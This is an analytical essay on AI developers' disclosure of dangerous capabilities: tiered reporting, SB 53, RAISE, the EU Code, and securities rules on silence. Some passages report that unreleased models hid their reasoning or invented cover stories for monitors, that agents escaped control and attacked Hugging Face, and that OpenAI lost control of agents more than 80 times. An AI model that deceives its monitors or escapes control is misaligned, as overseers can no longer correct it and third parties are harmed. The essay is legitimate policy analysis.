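| Which dangers the developer tested for | Yes, so that readers can see what is missing | Yes, with methods, to judge whether the tests were adequate | Yes, with test materials, to repeat the tests | As for the public, so that they can adopt good tests |
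| That a model crossed a capability threshold | Yes, after a short head start for defenders, so that people can prepare | At once, because it may need to act before release | At once, if they can reduce the danger | With the public, because earlier news may help imitators |
| How strong the capability is | Summary scores with margins of error, so that critics can challenge them | Full results, to inform policy | Full results in their own field, to check them | Summary scores, to know what to look for |
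| Flaws or weapon designs the model found | Software flaws after repair; weapon designs never, because no patch exists | Only the agency that handles the danger, to limit leaks | Software flaws at once, to those who can repair them | Only flaws in their own products, to repair them |
| How the developer obtained the capability | No, because this is a recipe | An outline, to estimate how soon others will have it | Only what a particular check requires | No, because they are best able to copy it |
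| How the company uses the model internally | Broad tasks and degree of autonomy, because an accident could affect outsiders | Details, including how much work people review, to assess the risk | Records and interviews, to verify the company's account | The public summary, because details reveal working methods |
| Weaknesses in the safeguards | Whether outsiders tested them and how serious the problems were, to show how far to trust them | Serious failures, to decide whether to intervene | Working bypasses, to test the repairs | Bypasses that may also defeat their own safeguards |

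### Checking what the public cannot see

When only a few outsiders see the details, everyone else depends on their judgment. But such access can help find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also found ways around safeguards after Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public versions.

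METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can still withhold from a published assessment. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

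Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

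This is a reasonable defence of withholding a method, but a poorer one of how Anthropic summarised its own estimate in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

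METR also read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public version had therefore left out some of the doubt as well as the detail. Writing "about two, and possibly more" would have given a rival almost no extra information. A public summary can omit the evidence for an estimate and still include its uncertainty.

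### Why release day is a poor deadline

Reporting on a model at its release is convenient because the developer is already testing it and writing its system card, but serious risks can arise months earlier. Before release, an employee could misuse the model, a thief could steal it, or the model could damage the company's systems or introduce hidden faults into the models it helps to build. A rule that requires reporting only at release would also exempt any model the company never releases.

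Tying disclosure to release also affects behaviour inside the company. Work that can delay a launch comes under pressure to finish quickly, so safety staff may rush the report. A company that dislikes disclosure gains a reason to keep its best models internal. And if only released models need a report, staff and regulators may assume that unreleased ones are safe.

Requiring a report before internal use would cover the danger earlier, but it could make the rush worse. The start of internal use is also hard to define, because staff may begin using a model while its training continues. Companies would resist announcing products they had not decided to sell.

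A regular schedule avoids most of these problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Auditors and regulators could learn immediately how a new model relates to earlier ones, and the public could learn after a short delay. The delay would protect launch plans and give the company time to decide what it can safely publish. A developer could also have to file a special report if, for some fixed period, it had used a model far more capable than any it had released.

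Any reporting schedule is weak in that readers must judge the current model from a report on the last one. This works only if models change slowly or the safeguards have some margin. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would have to shorten a 90-day reporting interval to about 47 days to keep the same amount of progress between reports.

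METR also disclosed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September and one in September to October. A quarterly report that described only the newest model could have omitted one of them, which is a good reason to also require a report after each major update.

The public can also misjudge the overall pace of progress if it sees only released models. The thezvi post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are counted. The post adds that, from the public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate.

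### The unreleased models of November 2026

By late November, the most alarming claims about AI concerned models the public could not use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some appeared to hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some people wanted to keep future models internal, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

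So many sources make it hard to doubt that the fear is real and fairly common. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous any one model is, because the article does not identify a model that failed a particular test or crossed a particular threshold, and frightened employees have more reason than calm ones to talk to a reporter. Some of the background was already public, including the role of unreleased models in the Hugging Face attack.

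OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which does not address the fear that the models are unsafe inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson came closer to addressing it, telling Mills that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic might accept the cost of moving more slowly or showing restraint. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither spokesperson confirmed or denied that the models escape control in tests.

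Using the four categories for internal models, either company could have given a fuller answer without revealing any training method. It could have told the public how long its internal models work unsupervised, whether anyone had tested the monitors against deliberate deception, and whether outsiders had checked. It could have given the test results themselves to a regulator.

OpenAI had published a different sort of fact two days before the article appeared. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist released internal measurements of how well the company's models predict data they have not seen. The measure is log-perplexity:

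log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word or code) that came next, and n is the number of tokens. Lower scores are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says that OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. A later model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began solving mathematical problems that had been open for years.

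Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads Pachocki's graph as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to the next internal model. OpenAI thus disclosed that a stronger unreleased model existed and roughly how much better it was at prediction. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a footnote attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. This outlines the causes without giving nearly enough detail to reproduce the improvement.

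The figures may still encourage imitators, because they suggest that better prediction continues to bring benefits and give rivals a score to aim for. But a rival cannot score its own model on the same scale without OpenAI's test sample and the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Microsoft had both and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Other rivals lack them, as do outside experts, who therefore cannot check the figures.

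A low score is also weak evidence about any particular danger. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* lists limitations that Pachocki admits: companies may measure perplexity differently, the score does not translate directly into performance on real tasks, and it doesn't capture what a model gains by reasoning before it answers. In OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and could do far more. A regulator who saw only this number would have missed most of the progress between them.

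### Racing and trade secrets

Critics of disclosure worry that such figures will make companies race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race. Each team chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. Teams that know how capable their rivals are take greater risks overall, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can win by being less careful. On this view, publishing the figures is dangerous even if nobody learns a method from them.

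The model leaves out the possibility that the teams agree on a limit. Pachocki published his figures partly to make such an agreement possible. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he wants developers to commit to not crossing limits based on perplexity and other measures until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Nobody can enforce a limit on something that companies keep secret. So whether the figures slow the race or speed it up depends on whether an agreement follows. Microsoft's decision to publish is slightly encouraging, because its score was clearly worse than OpenAI's best, although it may also have been pleased to show that it was near GPT-5.6 Sol.

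The figures could go first to a regulator or another trusted body, which could check compliance without showing each company where the others stood. This would answer much of the racing objection. It would also give the public less evidence that companies were keeping to the limit, so the body would need the right, which METR had, to report when a company had withheld something important.

Companies also object that such figures are trade secrets. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation whom thezvi quotes, replied that OpenAI's publication shows the information can't be that sensitive, and called on Anthropic to release its equivalent. His argument has some force but is incomplete, since disclosing the same figure could hurt one company more than another. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and thezvi notes that it was in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December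 and might face lawsuits over any number it published. A temporary legal obstacle like this justifies delaying publication, but not withholding the figure from a regulator that is allowed to receive it.

Trade secrecy is a much stronger reason to withhold how a company obtained a capability than to withhold whether the capability exists or whether anyone supervises the model. A company may also want to hide the latter facts because they would embarrass it. Charnock and colleagues concede that tiered disclosure cannot remove this drawback for the company, since a regulator who reads a confidential report may object to what the company is doing. People outside the company benefit from disclosure partly because it allows such objections.

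## What does the law require, allow and forbid developers to say?

California and the European Union already require tiered disclosure from the largest developers, who must publish some facts about dangerous capabilities and report others in confidence. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Other laws restrict what a developer may say. A publicly traded company must not mislead its shareholders with half-truths, and a developer that holds secret government contracts or receives surveillance orders may have to keep quiet about them.

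### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025), it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI development. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

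A large developer must publish its safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The developer therefore can't lawfully say nothing about a released model's dangers, but it chooses the tests, and the law does not specify how detailed the summary must be.

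The duty to publish this report begins when the developer makes a model available to a third party for use. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. OpenAI could have said nothing about Astra in early August without breaching this rule. Because no report is due on an unreleased model, readers can't infer from the lack of one whether the model is dangerous.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about internal deployment a developer should disclose. A developer that made no assessment would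 apparently have nothing to send, though its framework must describe how it assesses and manages these risks.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower for cyberattacks than for weapons. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, expert-level help from the model is enough, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. Read literally, this leaves out a model that makes a human hacker far more effective. A developer's own framework can cover such a model, as OpenAI's does, and large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish.

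SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a denial that later tests prove wrong is not necessarily a violation. If a reporter asks whether an unreleased model has crossed a threshold for catastrophic risk, and it has, the developer may confirm it or decline to answer, but a denial could bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

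This ban should make denials more believable and therefore refusals more revealing, since unraveling depends on speakers being unable to lie. The effect may be small, because $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it.

### Redactions and incidents

A developer may remove information from the documents it publishes if necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must tell readers what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving away the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years.

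The explanation for a redaction may itself reveal information, because readers may assume that results withheld for public safety are alarming. A trade-secret redaction reveals less about danger, since weak models can contain trade secrets too. A developer could avoid the problem by redacting the same results for every model, but SB 53 allows only necessary redactions, and hiding a harmless result does not directly protect anyone. The developer would have to argue that redacting harmless results is necessary to keep its other redactions from revealing anything. The law's text does not make clear whether that argument would succeed.

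Reports of critical safety incidents are also confidential. A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights (the numbers it learned in training), is not in itself reportable unless it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

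Mission Local reports that a state official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Hundreds of agents can therefore break into another company without the developer having to report it under SB 53. From 2027 the state will produce annual reports with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, but a total of zero would not rule out another attack of this kind.

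SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer must not stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, or retaliate against them for doing so. The law does not protect talking to journalists, so it would not cover an employee who described fears about unreleased models to Axios in November.

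### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same redaction rule and ban on misleading statements as SB 53, but sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations.

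The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A separate document, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), includes a safety chapter and sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies may also show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the Code.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (Code of Practice) |
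|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| What the developer publishes | Framework, and a risk summary with each release | The same | Summaries of the framework and model report, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What only authorities receive | Summaries of internal-use risk, and incident reports | The same | Full model report, and incident reports |
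| Regular updates to authorities | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market, with exceptions |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
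| Grounds for public redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to explain redactions to the public | Yes, as far as the secret allows | Yes, as far as the secret allows | None in the rule on publication |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

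New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statement. A company's absence from the list would be weak evidence about its capabilities, because it might have too little revenue to qualify, have no models in New York, or be breaking the law by not filing.

Developers disclose less to the public under the Code than under SB 53, but more to the authorities. Signatories normally send the EU's AI Office their model report by the time a model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The report should include facts that could change the wider risk, such as a training technique that makes powerful models much easier to build. Most of this would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must also describe how they have used the model, including to develop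 or evaluate other models, but that the Code does not specify which details of internal deployment to disclose.

A signatory need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A missing summary is good news if that is the reason, but the signatory may have decided that publication was unnecessary for some other reason, and it doesn't have to tell the public which reason applied. It also doesn't have to tell the public why a passage is missing from a published summary. A reader can sometimes learn more from the report that the developer published for California, where the developer would have to explain the same redaction.

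Signatories to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The Code covers incidents throughout a model's life, but the European Commission says the AI Act does not apply to research and development before a model's release. It is unclear how these two rules apply together when an unreleased model escapes from an internal test, as happened in the Hugging Face case.

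### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The office has since spoken openly about another investigation. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the suit alleges that OpenAI violated consumer protection law and created a public nuisance. Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) explains that the consumer law prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices.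 The law can therefore cover misleading safety claims that fall outside SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did, including by publishing technical and independent reports. No court has yet tested the allegations.

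The lawsuit has already made one confidential answer public. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which was more than it had disclosed publicly. In September, OpenAI had promised to err on the side of transparency in a published policy on disclosing such incidents. A reader who trusted that promise would have assumed that there were no incidents beyond those OpenAI had disclosed.

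The number came to sound more alarming as officials repeated it. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The admission does not establish that there were 80 attacks, because an agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone. The state says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas partly with redacted documents. SB 53's redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes, so it would not justify those redactions, though other laws might.

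The European Commission could not enforce the duties behind the Code until August, and it does not appear to have fined a developer under them.

### Silence and half-truths to shareholders

Securities law matters more once a developer's shares are publicly traded, as Anthropic's now are. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* cites a Yahoo Finance report that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in late November, so some shareholders may have lost money.

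American companies don't have to announce every important fact as soon as they learn it, but they must not tell half-truths. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, forbids a company from leaving out an important fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered silence rather than a half-truth. A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened demand for it. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings. Its share price fell by about 41% after it announced a drop in its storage business.

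The Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference between pure silence and a half-truth with a child who has eaten a whole cake. The child is silent if he tells his parents nothing, but he tells a half-truth if he says that he had dessert.

Anthropic would be telling investors a half-truth if it said that a new model had passed its biology tests and was nearly ready for release, while knowing that the model's cyber results would delay the launch. Saying nothing about the model would not be a half-truth. A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. The federal appeals court for the western states let shareholders sue Alphabet and Facebook over such warnings. A developer that tells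 investors its models "could" escape its controls should first check whether any already have.

Omissions are riskier in the documents for a public share offering. Investors can sue if a registration statement leaves out a fact the rules required, even if the omission doesn't make any other statement misleading. Those rules cover known uncertainties that are likely to affect the company's results. If Anthropic's offering documents did not mention a particular danger, that would be some evidence that its lawyers did not think the company had to disclose it, but weak evidence that the danger did not exist, because a model could help with a serious attack without affecting the company's revenue much.

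### "No comment" in the Supreme Court

The Court discussed the words "no comment" in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an American manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, then announced one in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued because they had missed the higher price. The Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and the size of its effect, and that a wish to keep the talks secret did not make them less important to investors.

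In footnote 17 the Court added that "'no comment' statements are generally the functional equivalent of silence". A company with no duty to speak may therefore use them. An appeals court had suggested that "no comment" had come to mean that merger talks were under way. The Supreme Court agreed that this might well be true if companies truthfully deny rumours when there are no talks and refuse to comment when there are. It noted that companies could adopt other policies, but declined to recommend one.

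If a company denies rumours whenever it truthfully can, refusing to comment on one effectively confirms it, although the refusal still legally counts as silence. A developer that wants to keep the answer secret therefore has to decide how it will respond to rumours before the first one appears, and the law largely leaves that decision to the developer.

Stock exchanges might not let a listed developer stay silent indefinitely. The New York Stock Exchange's rules call for a frank announcement when rumours or unusual trading suggest that important news has leaked. If a listed developer refuses to comment while its share price is swinging, it may therefore have nothing important to announce, or it may be breaking the exchange's rules.

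The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") forbids listed companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. If a company deliberately tells an analyst, or a shareholder likely to trade on the news, it must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure is accidental, it must tell the public promptly. The regulator has warned that telling an analyst the company is "still comfortable with" an old forecast can amount to confirming it. It suggests that companies that do not want to confirm a forecast say "no comment".

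Regulation FD still allows tiered disclosure. It does not cover reports to regulators, and it exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. A listed developer would be wise to get such an agreement from any testing partner that also owns its shares. Testing partners can be investors too. Google, for example, had invested in Anthropic before it joined Project Glasswing. If a listed developer says nothing publicly and follows the rule, ordinary investors can assume that it has not privately told professional investors more.

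### Secret contracts

Developers can usually choose whether to answer investors, but they may not be free to discuss secret government work. American industrial security rules forbid contractors to publicly release even unclassified information about a classified contract without approval. Many Pentagon contracts also require suppliers to get written approval before disclosing unclassified details that are not already public. Revealing classified information about codes or intercepted communications is a crime.

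If a classified contract covered the NSA's reported use of Mythos, Anthropic would have had to refuse to comment on it. But a company without such a contract is free to refuse too, so one refusal reveals little. Several companies' answers together could reveal much more. Suppose readers know that one of five developers supplies an agency with a model for hacking. Four deny that they are the supplier, and the fifth declines to comment. Readers can then identify the fifth as the supplier, even though it has kept its promise of secrecy. It can avoid this only if at least one other company also declines to comment.

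SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. New York's law has no equivalent clause, but valid federal law prevails over state law anyway. If a contract forbids a developer even to mention a fact, the developer may not be able to say that it has redacted something, so readers would not know that anything was missing. SB 53 also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the AI Act exempts AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The lack of a public report on a version built only for government use is therefore not evidence about what that version can do.

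Nuclear weapons are a special case because the US government has long interpreted the Atomic Energy Act as making information about their design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company produced it. All developers therefore have reason to leave detailed nuclear results out of their system cards, whether those results are alarming or reassuring, so readers can infer almost nothing from the omission.

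### Surveillance requests in bands

AI developers hold large numbers of private conversations, so governments are likely to ask them for data. The FBI can demand basic subscriber records with a national security letter, without a judge's approval. A special court can order companies to hand over the contents of communications for foreign intelligence purposes. Companies usually may not reveal that they have received these demands. Although the demands concern a company's users rather than the danger of its models, the rules for reporting them are a tested way to publish approximate information about something secret.

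After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, technology companies wanted to show how many requests they received. The Justice Department agreed in January 2014 to let them publish ranges, and Congress put a similar scheme into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Companies can choose among four kinds of report:

- Bands of 1,000 every six months, with separate figures for national security letters and for court orders that do or do not cover the contents of communications.
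- Bands of 500 every six months, with fewer separate figures.
- Bands of 250 every six months, for all requests combined.
- Bands of 100 once a year, for all requests combined, published at least a year late.

The lowest band always starts at zero, so a company that reports "0 to 249" may have received no requests in that period. The company can be more precise only by combining categories or waiting longer. The two more detailed reports exclude the first intelligence order for a new product for 540 days. For a newly launched chatbot, a low count would therefore be poor evidence that the government had issued no intelligence orders.

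A band still gives readers a maximum, and a rise from "0 to 249" to "250 to 499" means at least one additional request. A company that reports "0 to 249" has probably received at least one of these requests at some point, because a company that has never received one is under no gag order and can say so. The lack of any report is harder to interpret, because publishing is voluntary.

Twitter wanted to publish the exact number of national security requests it received in the second half of 2013, and to say "zero" for any kind it had not received. The FBI told it in 2014 that the figures were classified, and Twitter sued. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court applied the strictest constitutional test for limits on speech and found that the restriction met it. After reading classified evidence, the judges accepted that exact figures could help an adversary work out which services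 the government was watching and which were safer to use. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

A "zero" would have been especially useful to someone choosing a service to avoid surveillance. Once some companies could publish a zero, readers would also have suspected those that did not. The bands prevent this among companies that have received requests, but a company that has never received any can still say so.

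## Which disclosure rules stop silence from being read as an answer?

The reporting bands for surveillance requests don't hide whether a company received any, because a company that received none can say so instead of using a band. A rule that hides the answer has to bind companies with good news as tightly as companies with bad news. For a reply to reveal nothing about a capability, the company must be equally likely to give it whether or not the capability exists, and listeners must know this. A company that meets the first condition still fails the second if nobody believes it would also have refused to answer about a harmless model.

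### Five rules compared

In the earlier example, a reporter asks whether an unreleased model has crossed its developer's top cyber threshold, and a listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it has. The table shows the probability the listener assigns after silence or a "no comment" under each of five rules, assuming that the developer follows the rule and the listener knows it.

| Rule | Belief in a crossing after silence | What tends to go wrong |
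|---|---|---|
| Deny whenever the truthful answer is no, otherwise refuse | 100% | Every refusal is already an answer |
| Announce every crossing, otherwise say nothing | 0% | The developer delays one announcement |
| Always refuse | 20% | The developer denies a false rumour |
| Publish a fixed report at once, with every field filled in | No silence to interpret | The developer writes "not tested" to avoid a bad result |
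| Publish the same report one quarter late, and refuse questions in between | 10%, if the latest report said no | The developer publishes good news early |

Under the first two rules, people can tell from a developer's silence whether a crossing has occurred. This is harmless if the developer is content for everyone to know. But suppose a developer that always announces crossings wants to delay one announcement so that browser makers can fix the flaws its model has found. It must either give up the delay or mislead everyone who takes its silence for a "no".

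The fourth rule removes silence instead of disguising it. On a set date, the developer publishes a form that marks each dangerous capability as "crossed", "not crossed", "inconclusive" or "not tested". A developer can still avoid reporting a suspected crossing by skipping the test and writing "not tested". Suppose developers skip the test half the time when their model has crossed the threshold, because they suspect what it would show, and a tenth of the time when it hasn't. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance of a crossing should then raise that to 56% on seeing "not tested". The remedy is to set a date for each test as well as for the report. "Not tested" then means little before the test date, and developers who miss that date should write "overdue" instead.

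The fifth rule deliberately leaves some doubt. Suppose 10% of the models still below the threshold cross it each quarter, through further training or better supporting software. If the latest report shows that a model had not crossed three months ago, there is a 10% chance that it has crossed since, and a refusal to discuss the present doesn't change that figure. If the report shows that the model had already crossed, readers will be certain of that from then on.

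The developer can reduce the doubt that remains after a "no" by shortening the delay. At the same rate of crossing, a one-month delay leaves about 3% doubt, and a six-month delay leaves 19%. If progress sped up so that one model in five crossed each quarter, the developer would have to cut the delay to about six weeks to keep the doubt at 10%.

### When the rumour is false

A developer that always refuses to comment will eventually be tempted to deny a frightening rumour that is false. CorpComms Magazine's *D is for denial* (2022) explains that most corporate press officers avoid denying even false stories, because someone who has denied several has no safe answer when a journalist calls with a true one. Journalists can also use denials to find the truth by elimination. If a company is about to appoint a chief executive, they can suggest one candidate after another until the denials stop.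 A reporter could similarly ask whether a model can break into a browser, then a phone, then the controls of a power station.

Easterbrook (1987), a federal appeals judge, doubted in *Flamm v. Eberstadt* that companies were disciplined enough to refuse comment every time. The case concerned Microdot, which had quietly looked for a friendlier buyer while it fought a takeover bid. Easterbrook asked what a company in secret talks could say if a stock exchange inquired about a rumour. A "yes" would end the secrecy and a "no" would be fraud. He thought "no comment" amounted to a "yes", because "No corporation follows the CIA's policy of saying 'no comment' to every inquiry." The Supreme Court considered this suggestion a year later in *Basic*.

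Companies seem to have moved closer to the CIA's policy since then, at least on mergers. *Basic* made false denials risky but left "no comment" lawful. The day after the ruling, Lipton told his law firm's clients in *No Comment* (1988) that it emphasised the importance of that reply. LexisNexis' *Disclosure in M&A* (2011) reports that companies are advised to give the same reply to all merger questions, even when no deal is pending, so that they never have to change their answer when one begins.

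*How Does a Firm's Rumor Response Practice Affect Investors' Reactions to Rumors?* (Seto, 2022) cites Ahern and Sosyura's count of 501 merger rumours in the press. The rumoured targets declined to comment on 46% of the rumours, denied 4% and confirmed 3%. These figures don't show how many of the refusals concerned true rumours. If half of the refusals did, and the confirmations and denials were honest, companies refused to comment on about 88% of the true rumours they answered and 85% of the false ones. At those rates, a refusal would raise a listener's estimate that a rumour is true only from 20% to 21%. Ordinary companies can therefore come close to refusing without revealing the answer when the subject is narrow and everyone recognises it.

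AI developers don't yet have a habit of declining to comment on particular subjects, so they would have to say in advance which subjects they won't discuss. Answers to related questions can also reveal the result, so the policy needs a general description of what it covers, with examples. Someone who hasn't seen the test results should decide whether each new question is covered. A spokesperson who doesn't know whether the model crossed the threshold can't be influenced by the result, just as a doctor in a blinded drug trial can't favour the patients who got the drug.

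Stock exchange rules can lead people to read "no comment" as confirmation. The NYSE tells listed companies to deny or clarify false rumours promptly. A company that obeyed this but answered true rumours with "no comment" would be following the first rule in the table. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, which has its own rules, on 19 November. A developer listed on any exchange that requires denials needs a way to answer true and false rumours alike.

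Always refusing to comment has another drawback. In an experiment by Seto, 229 people with investing experience read a rumour about an invented uniform maker. Some read that it would probably win a contract worth 15–20% of its revenue, and others that it would probably lose one. Seto also told them either that the company had never commented on rumours or that it occasionally did. Participants expected the share price to move further in the direction of the rumour when the company never commented.

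The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the evidence was weaker for good and bad rumours taken separately, and the company's practice had no direct effect on willingness to invest. Seto proposes that people find a rumour's consequences easier to imagine when they don't also have to picture the company's possible replies. If that is right, a neutral refusal makes the rumour more persuasive. A report due on a known date might help, because it gives people a reason to expect an answer.

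### Leaks, early good news and corrections

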